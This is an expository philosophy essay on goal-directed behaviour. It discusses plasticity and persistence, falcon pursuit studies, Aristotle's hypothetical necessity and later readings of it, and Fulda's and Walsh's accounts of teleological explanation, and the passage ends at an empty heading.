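# Hypothetical necessity in goal-directed behaviour, and whether behavioural or dispositional accounts can explain it

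## What makes behaviour look goal-directed, and what is in dispute

Goal-directed behaviour tends towards a particular outcome and changes with the circumstances so that the outcome still comes about. Animals show it when they hunt or migrate. So do parts of animals, such as the kidneys when they keep the blood's water content steady, and some machines, such as thermostats. Aristotle called the relation between a goal and what it requires "hypothetical necessity". For example, if a falcon is to catch its prey, it must turn now. Philosophers and engineers took a new interest in the subject in the 1940s, when homing weapons and other self-correcting machines became common, and they still disagree about what all these systems share.

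A falcon's chase is a good place to begin, because biologists have measured one closely. Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons is modelled by the same guidance law*, worked with captive-bred gyrfalcons that had no experience of flying targets beyond one flight at a swung lure. The quarry was a remotely piloted robot bird with food strapped to its back. A falconer unhooded the falcon, the pilot launched the robot about 20 metres upwind, and if the falcon did not catch it at once the pilot flew it through a series of evasive turns. The falcons turned too. GPS loggers on bird and robot gave usable tracks for 20 flights by 13 birds, and one steering rule reproduced 18 of them, in whole or in their closing stretch, to within 1 per cent of the distance flown. Missile engineers know the rule as proportional navigation:

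falcon's rate of turn = N × rate at which the line of sight to the target turns

N is constant within each flight. Its median for these birds was 1.2, so when the line of sight turned by ten degrees, the falcon's heading typically turned by about twelve.

Two features of such a chase now serve as the marks of goal-directed behaviour, and Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both using a falcon as the example. A system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A falcon put down anywhere in a grassy field will make its way towards prey nearby. A system has *persistence* if it stays on course for the outcome by compensating for *perturbations*, which are changes that would otherwise keep it from the outcome. When the prey swerves, the falcon turns to follow it. The robot's turns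 were perturbations, since a falcon that flew straight on would have missed. A perturbation can also come from inside the system, as when a wing muscle tires. No system compensates for everything (a broken wing ends the chase), so persistence always holds within some range, and both marks come in degrees.

Both marks are needed to identify the catch as the goal. A long chase leaves a falcon tired wherever it starts, so by plasticity alone tiredness would count as a goal of the chase. But the falcon does not adjust its behaviour to make sure it gets tired. If a tail wind makes the chase easier, for example, the falcon does not fly harder to compensate.

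Writers define persistence and plasticity differently. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, defines persistence as keeping to a trajectory despite perturbations and plasticity as changing trajectory to deal with them, so the falcon's swerve is plasticity on Fulda's definition and persistence on Tugby's. *Living systems are targeted* (2025), a critique of the theory that external fields guide goal-directed systems, presents that theory as defining persistence as returning to the same trajectory after a perturbation and plasticity as finding a trajectory from various starting points. Most of this is a difference over labels. Tugby uses the terms as Ernest Nagel did, the philosopher of science whose analysis most later writers argue with. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add a more substantive requirement. An action should start in relation to a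 goal and stop because the system has registered success or has coherently given up, so a falcon that kept swerving after the catch would fail their test.

A *goal* is the outcome towards which a system's behaviour is directed, whether or not the system reaches it and whether or not anything inside the system represents it. The falcon's goal is a catch even when it misses. *Means* are whatever the system does or has that serves the goal, such as the falcon's left turn and its talons. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would happen, or would have happened, if things were different, such as "If the robot had gone right, the falcon would have gone right." A thing's *modal profile* is all the counterfactuals that are true of it ("modal" means concerning possibility and necessity). Part of a wine glass's modal profile is that it would break if it fell on stone and would survive a fall onto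 a cushion. Relations have modal profiles too. For example, if a spark caused a fire, then, other things equal, there would have been no fire without the spark.

A *disposition* is a property tied to a characteristic response under characteristic conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. The glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. Two objects that have always behaved alike can therefore differ in their dispositions, because they would respond differently under some conditions. Philosophers agree that dispositions and counterfactuals are closely related, but they disagree about whether a disposition is anything more than the counterfactuals associated with it.

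### Why the record of a chase is not enough

Persistence and plasticity concern what a system would do, but a track on a map shows only what it did. If the pilot had flown the robot dead straight, the falcon would have flown nearly straight too, and its track, seen from above, would have looked like that of a thrown stone. Four of the modelled flights came close to this. Brighton and colleagues got their lowest values of N, under 0.5, on nearly straight stretches, and they regard those estimates as unreliable. This is because, where the line of sight hardly turns, a bird that would respond to every turn of its prey leaves the same track as one that would respond to none.

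Tracks with plenty of turning can also mislead. *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points* (Brighton, Kloepper and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed 62 attacks by Swainson's hawks on bats streaming out of a cave in dense swarms, and found no evidence that the movements of the bat a hawk finally grabbed at had steered the hawk. Proportional navigation towards that bat still fitted the tracks with a median error of about 2 per cent of the path length, which could be mistaken for evidence of pursuit. Replacing the moving bat with the fixed point where it ended up cut the error by about half, and modelling the attack as a plain turn of constant radius into the swarm cut it to 0.3 per cent.

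To explain the difference, they contrast a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as the target moves, with an arrow, which the archer cannot control after release. The two differ in how they would respond if the target moved differently. Similarly, if a bat had dodged, a hawk pursuing it would have turned after it, while a hawk flying a fixed curve would have continued and grabbed at another bat. The second hawk may well have the goal of catching *a* bat, but it seems to lack the goal of catching *that* bat. We cannot distinguish these goals from a single flight path.

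Records are still useful, since comparing many of them provided evidence against pursuit. Experimenters can also create the perturbations themselves, as the robot's pilot did. Tugby's *Teleology* describes the general test, which is to place a system in different situations and see whether its behaviour changes so as to reach some supposed goal. But any series of trials is finite, and the claim that a falcon is trying to catch the robot also covers turns that no pilot ever flew. Nagel slipped into counterfactuals when he described the regulation of water in the blood. In the passage Tugby quotes, Nagel says that if there had been more or less water, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have modified their activity to match.

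### Goals and functions

The goal of a behaviour is different from the function of a part, though the two are easily confused. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, illustrates the difference with a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Goals belong to behaviours and processes, and to the systems that engage in them. If the goal of a swallow's flight south is to reach a warmer climate, we can also call that the swallow's goal. Many more things have functions. Tugby's examples are coat pegs and fridge magnets, which perform functions when people use them but are far too simple to pursue anything.

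Nagel, and Christopher Boorse after him, held that a thing has a function when it contributes to a goal of some system, as shivering contributes to keeping the body at about 37°C. Other theories explain functions without goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes some based on a trait's past natural selection and others based on its contribution to a capacity of the whole organism. Theorists commonly want an account of function to exclude lucky uses, such as noses holding up spectacles, and to allow for malfunction, though some reject the second requirement.

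When a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two may differ. Larry Wright's example was freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. He argued that their goal is constant light, which experimenters can establish with lamps, while the function of the movement is a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology, noting that light is the main cue but the benefit is more likely to be something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. Wright's point still holds, because the plankton would still be tracking one thing and benefiting from another. A bird's courtship dance, by contrast, seems to have attracting mates as both its goal and its function.

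### Three questions

There is some reason to think that behaviour described without purposive words can capture the pattern. The definitions of plasticity and persistence refer to outcomes, disturbances and compensating changes, and Tugby points out that they can be stated in wholly causal language. They can also be tested. But both definitions start from "a specific outcome", and someone has to say which. This can be difficult in cases like the hawks, where the same attack is compatible with a goal that concerns one bat and a goal that concerns any bat in the swarm. Considering what the hawk would have done in other circumstances narrows the choice, but it is unclear whether this can narrow it to one goal without using the notion of a goal along the way.

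Suppose goal-directedness is a disposition, so that the falcon turned left because it was disposed to do whatever a catch required. It is unclear whether this explains the turn causally. The same difficulty arises with "The glass broke because it was fragile." Fragility may be a cause of the breaking. Or the sentence may mean only that the glass was of a breakable sort, in which case the causes are the blow and the molecular structure. With the falcon, there is a further possibility that the explanation was never meant to be causal.

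The remaining question is whether a behavioural or dispositional account can explain mistakes. A falcon that turns left when its prey has gone right seems to have made a mistake, whereas a glass that survives a hammer blow has not, even if its survival is surprising. Fulda explains the difference with a *normative requirement*, a relation that sets a standard for a response rather than merely making it likely. A system with a certain goal ought to do whatever that goal requires in its present situation, and its response is appropriate or inappropriate by that standard. But a falcon that regularly turns too late seems to have a disposition to turn at just that moment, so each turn is exactly what its dispositions would lead one to expect. Calling the turn *late* holds it to a standard, and a behavioural or dispositional account needs to explain where that standard comes from.

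### The positions

On reductive behavioural accounts, to be goal-directed is to behave plastically and persistently with respect to some outcome, so one could in principle drop the word "goal". The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave the best-known early statement of this approach in 1943. Reductive dispositional accounts appeal instead to what the system is disposed to do, and analyse that disposition into counterfactuals that mention no goals. Some readers find this view in Nagel.

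Realists hold that counterfactuals about behaviour depend on goal-directedness, rather than the reverse. In Tugby's version, the falcon would follow the robot left or right *because* it is goal-directed, and its goal-directedness is a genuine property that no set of counterfactuals can replace. He suggests that this property may itself be an irreducible disposition, which philosophers call a power. A dispositional account can therefore be either reductive or non-reductive.

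Fulda, building on the work of the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh, holds that teleological explanation, which explains a thing by the goal it serves, is not causal. On this view, we can explain the falcon's turn both by the nerves and muscles that produce it and by the goal that requires it, and neither explanation displaces the other. This view is compatible with realism, which Fulda also accepts.

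Finally, some hold that talk of goals or functions is shorthand for facts about natural selection or feedback. On the feedback view, saying that a missile or a falcon has a purpose means that it keeps correcting its course using signals from the target. Selection theorists such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed their accounts mainly for functions, and explain a trait's function by how its past effects helped preserve it.

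Okasha doubts the assumption, made by most of these positions, that goal-directed systems have something in common. A tadpole becomes a frog, a salamander regrows a limb and a salmon finds its natal stream by quite different processes, and we learn nothing about how the others work by understanding one. He adds that people have a well-documented tendency, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none. He thinks the best candidate for a common feature is an inner state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. If no common feature is found, or if the one found picks out the wrong processes, he would conclude that these phenomena do not form a natural kind and that people project goals onto them.

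## Aristotle's saw: what a goal makes necessary

In the *Physics*, Aristotle explains hypothetical necessity with the example of a saw. A saw is for sawing, he says, and nothing could do this job unless it was iron. So a saw has to be iron *if* there is to be any sawing. At the end of the chapter, he adds that sawing is a particular way of dividing things, which takes teeth of a particular kind, and that only iron can provide them.

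Aristotle gives a parallel example in *On the Parts of Animals*. An axe must be hard to split wood, and it must be bronze or iron to be hard. Aristotle regards a living body and each of its parts as instruments too, so he thinks they must also have a certain character and consist of certain materials to do their work. His simplest example of this kind of necessity is food, which an animal cannot live without.

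### How this differs from the fall of a stone

According to Aristotle, a stone also falls by necessity, but for a different reason. It is a stone's nature to fall when nothing holds it up, whether or not the fall is useful. In *Posterior Analytics*, he adds that a stone can also move upwards by a different kind of necessity, when something forces it against its natural tendency. Rain, like the stone, falls by nature. Ariew's *Platonic and Aristotelian Roots of Teleological Arguments in Cosmology and Biology* summarises Aristotle's explanation that rising vapour must cool, turn into water and come down. If the rain spoils a man's crop on the threshing floor, it does so by coincidence.

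In these cases earlier conditions settle what happens later. Aristotle thought that his contemporaries tried to explain too much in this way. He illustrated the mistake with someone who says that the wall of a house came about because heavy stones sank to the bottom, lighter earth settled above them, and wood, the lightest, ended up on top. Aristotle grants that there would be no wall without materials like these. But the wall is there to shelter and protect things, and an explanation based on weights leaves that out.

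If there is to be a saw, there must first be iron, but iron does not make a saw inevitable. Aristotle makes the general point in *On the Parts of Animals*, where he says that what is yet to be, such as health or a man, necessitates the things that come before it, but these earlier things do not necessitate it.

He compares this with geometry, where the nature of a straight line is the premise and it follows that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. In the case of a house, the *end* takes the place of the premise. If there is to be a house, there must be bricks and stones, but having them does not guarantee that there will be a house. Aristotle calls the end a starting point of the reasoning and not of the action, so the future house does not have to act on the present bricks. A builder reasons back from the house to the materials it requires, and then starts building with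 them.

Both kinds of necessity can apply to one event. Aristotle's example is breathing. Air must flow in for us to live, and the alternation of heat and cooling in the body also necessarily drives air in and out. Rosen (2018), in *The Varieties of Necessity in Aristotle's Physics II.9*, gives a more everyday example. When someone puts a fire under a pan to fry eggs, the pan heats up because fire heats things, and also for the sake of frying the eggs.

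Rosen calls the necessity with which fire heats things "aimless necessity", and thinks it consists in having a cause with no goal of its own, such as heat or heaviness. Most commentators take it to mean that things could not be otherwise. One reason to side with Rosen is that necessity in their sense would contrast poorly with purpose, since Aristotle believed that the outermost sphere of the heavens rotates both necessarily and for the sake of something.

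### Cooper's reading and its rivals

Most scholars follow John Cooper on what Aristotle meant, and Fulda cites him too. In *Hypothetical Necessity and Natural Teleology* (1987), Cooper holds that the supposition in a hypothetical necessity is always a goal. Many things are necessary given something else but involve no goal, so they aren't hypothetically necessary in this sense. In Cooper's example, New York must be north of Princeton, given that New York is north of New Brunswick and New Brunswick is north of Princeton.

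A sentence can mention a goal without stating what the goal requires. *Anankastic Conditionals and Related Matters*, a talk by von Fintel and Iatridou (2006), compares two sentences from the philosopher R. M. Hare. One advises anyone who wants sugar in their soup to ask the waiter, and the other advises them to see a doctor. Only asking the waiter is a means of getting the sugar. The advice to see a doctor treats the craving as a symptom.

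On Cooper's reading, a hypothetically necessary thing must also be an indispensable condition that lies outside the end. He cites Aristotle's warning in the *Eudemian Ethics* against mistaking breathing or being awake for parts of a good human life, when they are only things nobody can live well without. Cooper thinks we should also avoid the reverse mistake of treating something essential to an animal's nature as a mere precondition of that nature.

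Aristotle writes that "necessity is in the matter", and Cooper accordingly holds that matter contributes the necessity. Wax is unsuitable for a saw because it is soft and the teeth would bend. The wish to saw does not by itself rule out wax. So the goal determines the job, but which materials can do it depends on their natures, which they have whether or not anyone has a goal. *Aristotle on Physical Necessity and the Limits of Teleological Explanation* (2002) makes a related case against commentators who find only hypothetical necessity in Aristotle's natural world. It argues that the elements move and interact by unconditional necessities, which also govern everything made of them, including artefacts.

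Finally, Cooper separates indispensable means from merely helpful ones. Aristotle distinguishes saying that something "cannot be otherwise" from saying that "it is at least good thus". Cooper takes both remarks to concern means to the same end, a human life. He counts means as hypothetically necessary only if a human life would be impossible without them. Other means let people live it more efficiently or comfortably.

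Rosen disagrees with Cooper about what "hypothetically necessary" means. After examining how Aristotle uses the phrase elsewhere, he concludes that it means only "necessary on an assumption", so New York's position relative to Princeton would count as hypothetically necessary. But he agrees that the passage about the saw describes something an end needs, and he takes Aristotle to analyse this need much as Cooper does. On this analysis, a thing is needed when, necessarily, if the end will be attained then the thing is in place, so the disagreement makes little difference to the saw. Fulda follows Cooper in tying the phrase to goals, but does not restrict it to indispensable means.

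*Hypothetical and Simple Necessity in Aristotle's Physics II.9*, a conference abstract, departs further from Cooper by denying that the chapter contrasts two directions of necessity. On its reading, the natures of the stones and wood cause the wall to come about either way, and Aristotle objects that his opponents leave out the goal, without which any property of the materials could be said to matter. This may be right about the wall, but it would be hard to extend to *On the Parts of Animals*, where Aristotle explicitly contrasts the two directions.

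### What follows from the necessity, and what does not

Let G stand for the attainment of the goal and M for the means. Then the claim is:

In circumstances C, necessarily, if G is to be attained, then M.

In symbols this is □(G → M), where □ means "necessarily" and the circumstances C limit what counts as possible. Equivalently, G is impossible without M in those circumstances. In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle derives this use of "necessary" in the same way from the basic idea of what cannot be otherwise. He says we call a thing necessary when some good is not possible without it. One of his examples is a man who has to sail to Aegina to get his money. The example also shows why the formula needs C. The man has to sail because Aegina is an island, and only as long as the money is there and nobody will bring it to him.

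The word "necessarily" applies to the whole conditional, not to M alone, so □M does not follow from □(G → M). A smith who makes a saw must use iron, but he did not have to use iron, because he did not have to make a saw. Even if he does make one, it follows only that he uses iron. To show that M is necessary without qualification, we would also have to show that attaining the goal is necessary. Rosen thinks Aristotle himself calls the means only hypothetically necessary because the ends in question might not be achieved.

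It also does not follow that G explains M. Iron rusts, so if a saw has to be iron, it has to be something that rusts. Given the goal, rusting is then as necessary as hardness, but no smith makes a saw of iron *so that* it will rust. Similarly, the falcon could not have caught the robot if the air had been too thin to fly in, but the falcon's wanting to catch something does not explain why the air was thick enough. Aristotle recognised by-products in animals. Rosen lists, for example, the shedding of deer's horns, which Aristotle says fall off from necessity because they are solid and therefore heavy.

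So when Aristotle calls the end "the cause of the matter", he is claiming more than hypothetical necessity. Ariew gives the example of eyelids, which are hypothetically necessary for protecting the eyes because the eyes would have no protection without them. But Ariew, following Cooper, also takes Aristotle to mean that if the eyes had not needed protection, there would have been no material there to form eyelids. This second claim is close to the converse of the first and does not follow from it, since someone who thought eyelids were an accident of how skin grows could still agree that eyes need them.

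Ariew reads Aristotle as using regularity to argue for the further claim. In the usual conditions, a sperm and an egg nearly always produce a newborn. Coincidences are rare, so this can hardly be one, and the better explanation is that the materials are there for the sake of the newborn. The argument's weakness is that it depends on having listed all the alternatives. Aristotle compared goals with coincidence and the movements of simple materials, but a modern biologist would add inheritance and natural selection.

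### A river with three crossings

Aristotle's saw is a favourable case for hypothetical necessity because iron seems to be the only material that would work, although Egyptian carpenters were using copper saws some two thousand years before Aristotle. Goal-directed systems are rarely restricted to one means, because their plasticity often gives them several that would suffice, none of which is strictly necessary.

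Suppose that a traveller wants to be on the far bank of a river by nightfall. She could use a bridge, a boat or a ford, and she takes the bridge. The bridge was not necessary, since she would also have got across by boat or on foot. All that her goal made necessary was that she use one of the three:

□(G → (bridge or boat or ford))

Suppose a flood makes the ford impassable. Her goal then requires the bridge or the boat. If someone has also taken the boat, her goal requires the bridge, and for the first time we can write □(G → bridge). The bridge became necessary because the other ways across were no longer available, even though the bridge itself didn't change.

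People and animals can act for the sake of a goal in ways the goal does not require, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain behaviour by hypothetical necessity. "She took the bridge because getting across required it" is true after the flood and the loss of the boat, but false before. Yet in both situations she took the bridge *in order to* get across. Similarly, when the robot went left, the falcon had to turn left to catch it, but probably not by exactly twelve degrees, because a slightly wider or tighter turn would also have led to a catch.

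Rosen considers the strict condition "clearly too strong" and suggests a weaker one, on which a thing is needed if the end could not *reliably* be attained without it. On this condition, the traveller still needs a crossing, as we would want, even though she might fall in and happen to be washed up on the far bank. But the condition does not help with the choice between the crossings, since all three are reliable.

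The circumstances C should include the state of the river and the traveller's abilities, but leave open which crossing she uses. Adding to C the fact that she never went near the boat or the ford would also make the bridge necessary, but by the same method we could make anything she did necessary.

We could also describe the goal in more detail. If she wanted to cross with dry feet and without paying a boatman, the bridge was the only way. People often leave such details unsaid. Von Fintel and Iatridou discuss an example, which they credit to Kjell Johan Sæbø, that anyone who wants to go to Harlem has to take the A train. Taken strictly, this is false if there is also a taxi, but it may be true of someone who wants to get there cheaply and fast. But we can invent a goal detailed enough to require almost any action, so we would need independent evidence that the traveller cared about dry feet,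 such as her walking a mile upstream to avoid wading.

The safest response is to accept that only the disjunction is necessary, as Aristotle did when he wrote that an axe must be "bronze or iron". This makes the explanation less specific, because the goal now explains why the traveller used some crossing but not why she used the bridge. The explanation becomes less informative as the list of alternatives grows. Once the list includes every possible way across, her goal requires only that she get across somehow, which is true of anyone who wants to cross a river.

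In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes how people choose in such cases. When several means could produce an end, they look for the one by which it is "most easily and best produced". When there is only one, they work out how to bring it about. This account could explain the choice of the bridge, but it relies on comparing means, and Aristotle was describing people who deliberate. It is less clear what in a plant would compare means.

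### Fulda's wider definition

Fulda includes a comparison with other means in his definition of hypothetical necessity. He counts a means as hypothetically necessary for a goal if, in the circumstances, it is necessary for attaining the goal, "or no worse than anything else", or good enough. He presents this as following Aristotle, and derives counterfactuals from it about what the system would have done if its goal had required something else.

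Suppose that the bridge and the boat would each get the traveller across 95 times out of 100, and the ford 80 times. None of them is strictly necessary. The bridge and the boat both qualify under the definition, because no other option is better. The ford qualifies only if 80 times out of 100 is good enough. As Fulda wants, the traveller's goal can therefore explain why she took the bridge, even though she had other options. The definition still excludes actions that would not help, such as sitting down on the near bank.

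But "no worse" and "good enough" need a scale, and the goal does not obviously provide one. If the goal is only to get across, the natural scale is the chance of getting across. Ranking the crossings by speed or comfort brings in further goals. "Good enough" also needs a threshold, and the goal of reaching the far bank doesn't determine whether 80 is above it. An option can also be no worse than anything else and still be bad. If the bridge was rotten and every other crossing was equally hopeless, stepping onto the bridge would still count as hypothetically necessary.

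The definition also gives up the inference that made Aristotle's notion a kind of necessity. If a saw must be iron, then without iron there will be no saw. But on Fulda's definition the bridge may be "necessary" even though the traveller can do without it. Cooper reads Aristotle as putting such means in the other class, with things that are "at least good thus". On that reading, Fulda's relation is not Aristotle's, though it may be useful.

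A goal also explains less when two means are equally good. Fulda says that citing the goal and the circumstances explains why a system did one thing rather than another. This can explain why the system crossed by the bridge rather than staying on the near bank, or rather than using the ford if the ford is worse. But it can't explain why the system used the bridge rather than an equally good boat, because the goal would have contributed just as much to explaining the use of the boat.

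The wider definition has its most awkward consequence when combined with Fulda's claim that, other things equal, a system is required to do whatever is hypothetically necessary for its goal. Under the strict definition, this claim is at least consistent. Under the wider one, the bridge and the boat are both hypothetically necessary, so the traveller is required to take both, although either would be enough and she can hardly take both at once. Fulda could avoid this by saying that the traveller's goal permits each of them and requires only that she take one or the other. But that disjunction is what was necessary in the strict sense, and something else would then have to explain why she took the bridge, for example that the road she was on led to it.

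## A cheetah and a gazelle: how the means vary with the goal and the circumstances

Aristotle's formula specifies what a goal requires, but not whether anyone will do it. A saw has to be iron even if no smith will make one from iron. To get from the requirement to behaviour, we have to add that the system tends to do whatever its goal requires, and would have done something else if the goal had required something else.

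Fulda illustrates this with a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left. If it had gone right, the cheetah would have followed, and if it had run straight on, so would the cheetah. Fulda generalises from such cases to two counterfactuals. Let M be what the system actually does and G its actual goal, and let M* and G* be alternatives to them. Then, other things equal:

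1. If attaining G had required M* rather than M, the system would have done M*.
2. If the system's goal had been G* rather than G, the system would have done M*.

In the first counterfactual, the circumstances change and the goal stays the same, as when the gazelle goes right instead of left. In the second, the goal changes. A cheetah heading for a waterhole straight ahead would have carried on past the gazelle. The second counterfactual needs a small qualification, because M* has to be what the new goal requires, which may be the same as M. If the waterhole were on the left, a thirsty cheetah and a hunting one would both turn left.

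Fulda takes the counterfactuals from Walsh and from Scott Sehon, a philosopher of action who applies them to people. According to a review of Sehon's book *Free Will and Action Explanation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his version of the first counterfactual is that an agent who did one thing for a goal would, other things equal, have done another if achieving the goal in her circumstances had required it. To judge whether an agent had the goal we attribute to her, he asks whether this counterfactual holds, whether her behaviour suited the goal given what she knew and intended, and whether the goal was of value to her. In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom* (2008), Sehon calls his account non-causal and holds that we explain an action by citing the state of affairs the agent was directing it towards. Fulda and Walsh apply the same counterfactuals to organisms that have no thoughts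 about their goals.

A lot depends on the phrase "other things equal". If catching the gazelle had required flying, the cheetah would not have flown. If the gazelle had turned behind a bush, unseen, the cheetah would have run on. And if the chase had gone on long enough, the cheetah would have given up. So the first counterfactual holds only when the animal can make the required response, can detect that it is needed, and still has the same goal.

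We can check the first two of these conditions separately, for example by measuring the cheetah's speed and eyesight. The third is harder. When the gazelle turns right and the cheetah runs straight on, either the cheetah has failed to do what its goal required or it no longer has that goal, and the counterfactual is compatible with both. Anyone who hopes to define having a goal by these counterfactuals therefore needs a way to tell that the goal has stayed the same that doesn't depend on already knowing what the goal is.

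### What each counterfactual predicts

Fulda compares the two counterfactuals with those of ordinary causation. If c causes e, then e would not have happened without c, and e would happen if c did. Suppose the gazelle in fact turned left and this caused the cheetah to turn left. The table shows what follows for the cheetah in each of three situations.

| If the gazelle… | Causal claim: its left turn causes the cheetah's left turn | Goal: catching the gazelle | Different goal: a waterhole straight ahead |
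|---|---|---|---|
| turns left | turns left | turns left | goes straight on |
| turns right | does not turn left | turns right | goes straight on |
| stops | does not turn left | makes for the place where it stands | goes straight on |

When the gazelle does not turn left, the causal claim implies only that the cheetah won't turn left either. We can also work out from the goal what the cheetah will do instead. In Fulda's terms, a causal explanation shows why an event happened rather than not, while an explanation by a goal shows why the system did one thing rather than another.

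The comparison is a little unfair to causal explanation, though. Causal claims can also be about variables, as in the philosopher James Woodward's theory, on which Fulda relies. If the cheetah's direction depends causally on the gazelle's direction, then the causal column should be the same as the column for catching the gazelle. To tell them apart, we need a case in which following the gazelle is a poor way to catch it. Suppose the gazelle turns left to run round a thicket and will come out on the right. A cheetah that always turns the way its prey turns will go left, whereas one that does what catching the gazelle requires may go right and meet it on the other side.

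The last two columns of the table form a grid, with circumstances down the side and goals along the top. The first counterfactual corresponds to moving down a column, and the second to moving across a row. We could make a similar grid for the gazelle, whose goal is to escape. The cheetah's responses would be the gazelle's circumstances, so each animal keeps changing what the other's goal requires.

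Stovall (2024), in *The Teleological Modal Profile and Subjunctive Background of Organic Generation and Growth*, develops a two-dimensional array into a formal method and applies it to ferns and cacti as well as to the cheetah and gazelle. The array's entries are *subjunctive conditions*, which describe what would happen in different circumstances. Stovall starts from the fact that organisms would still develop and grow under various influences characteristic of their species. A cactus would survive a drought that would kill a fern. He uses the array's two dimensions to explain, in part, what we mean when we call an organism's activity purposive. On his account, "purposive" describes a whole pattern of conditions, which a single fern or a single chase could never fully display.

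The reference to species helps clarify "other things equal". Cheetahs don't characteristically fly, so a cheetah's failure to fly would not count against its having the goal of catching a gazelle. But Stovall's theory is about what purposive talk means. Two people who disagree about whether goals are causes could accept the same array, and would then disagree about why its entries are true.

### Romeo and the iron filings

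The thicket resembles an example from William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares Romeo's pursuit of Juliet with the movement of iron filings towards a magnet. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, uses the comparison to explain what is distinctive about goals. If you put a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings will press against it indefinitely, but Romeo will find a way round whatever blocks his path to Juliet if he can.

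The filings do satisfy the first counterfactual while nothing is in the way. If you move the magnet left or right, they follow it. They fail only when the card is there and they would have to move away from the magnet for a while to reach it. So the counterfactual is easy to satisfy over a narrow range of circumstances, and a claim that something has a goal is stronger the wider the range it covers. Romeo's range is wide but not unlimited, since some walls would keep him out too.

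Some cases fall between Romeo and the filings. Fulda mentions *Stentor roeseli*, a single-celled organism that has several ways of avoiding an irritant. Experimenters have shown that it switches between them in a non-random order. A cell can therefore change its response without having anything like Romeo's mind, although following a sequence of responses is less impressive than finding a new route.

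Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, sets a higher standard for purpose, which he illustrates with an imaginary creature called the Blob. It appears in your garden and crawls across the grass. When you drop it in the swimming pool, it works out a new pattern of movement and gets itself out. Stout thinks this shows only the adaptability of a simple animal. Then the Blob heads for a bowl of milk, and you keep moving the bowl. It goes off to a patch of bamboo, breaks off a stem, and comes back to jab you in the shins until it can get to the milk. Stout is now ready to say it has a purpose, because it seems to do whatever is the best way of getting the milk in the circumstances. By this standard, a cheetah that turned when the gazelle turned would be rather weak evidence of a goal, and one that went round the far side of the thicket would be better evidence.

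James thought that in the lover's case the end is fixed and the path can vary. Nahas considers this simplification useful but misleading, because agents also change or reorder their goals as the situation changes. An animal looking for food may flee if something frightens it. This is why we need the second counterfactual as well as the first. Persistence can also be a poor guide to whether something is an agent, since the filings persist indefinitely without being agents.

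### Walsh's argument

Denis Walsh uses the dependence of means on goals to argue that goals explain behaviour in their own right. He starts *Mechanism and purpose (2012)* by accepting that mechanistic explanation is complete. On that view, the cheetah's nerves and muscles account for its every movement without reference to its goal.

1. A scientific explanation needs an *invariance relation* and an *elucidating description*. The invariance relation is a stable pattern in which one thing would change if another did. The elucidating description shows how the two are connected.
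2. In a mechanistic explanation, the invariance relation holds between a mechanism and its effect. If different nerves had fired, the cheetah would have moved differently. The elucidating description tells us how the mechanism produces the effect, here by making certain muscles contract.
3. In a teleological explanation, it holds between the goal and the means. If the goal had been different, the cheetah would have done something different. The elucidating description tells us how the means contributes to the goal, here by bringing the cheetah closer to the gazelle.
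4. Both explanations are complete, and we would lose something by replacing either with the other.
5. So one event can have two complete explanations that are independent of each other.

The conclusion contradicts the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's "explanatory exclusion principle". Walsh (2013), in *Varieties of Invariance*, argues that explanations have two parts. An explanation has to identify something in the world that is related in the right way to what we are explaining, and it has to describe that relation so that we understand it.

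The fourth step is plausible. An account of the muscles behind a left turn leaves out the fact that quite different movements would have served the same goal if the gazelle had gone right, and we can't learn anything about the muscles from the goal. But the third step might suggest that the explanation by the goal is causal, whereas Nahas and Fulda understand it to be *non-causal*. Woodward uses invariance to identify causes, roughly by asking whether changing one thing would be a way of changing another. Fulda proposes the same test for goals, which is to change the goal or the circumstances and see whether the means change systematically. If goals pass a test for causes, we need some further reason to deny that they are causes.

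Walsh's further reason is that the two explanations differ in their elucidating descriptions. A cause explains its effect by producing it, while a goal explains its means because the means are conducive to the goal. Fulda adds that a goal *requires* its means, whereas a cause does not require its effect in this sense. We do learn different things from the two explanations, but it is less clear that the underlying dependence differs, since we can often describe one causal relation in several ways, depending on what our audience wants to understand.

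Even if Walsh is right that the cheetah's behaviour has two complete explanations, both might still be causal. Stout gives the example of a gas released in a room, where a sensor on the far side registers ten molecules after twenty seconds. We can explain this by diffusion, which depends on things like air pressure and currents, or by the positions and velocities of the individual molecules. Stout regards these as two distinct mechanisms, and both are causal. If he is right, Kim's principle is false even for causal explanations.

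In Walsh's defence, many philosophers consider some explanations elsewhere in science non-causal. Nahas discusses the biologist R. A. Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If one sex becomes rarer, parents that produce more of it have an advantage, which moves the ratio back towards equality. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that this explanation does not depend on how a population reached that ratio, because it would have reached the same ratio from other starting points. Nahas suggests that explanations by goals can be non-causal in a similar way. On this view, causal processes make the counterfactuals linking goals to means true, but the counterfactuals provide the explanation.

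Stout thinks philosophers call these explanations non-causal only out of desperation. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know what made it happen, and we often answer by citing a goal, so he concludes that the answer must be causal. This is a reasonable account of what people expect from an answer, but it does not show that the goal itself is the cause. When we hear that the cheetah turned left to catch the gazelle, we may be satisfied because we assume that the cheetah was hungry and saw the gazelle, which are ordinary causes.

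### Taylor's law and Noble's objection

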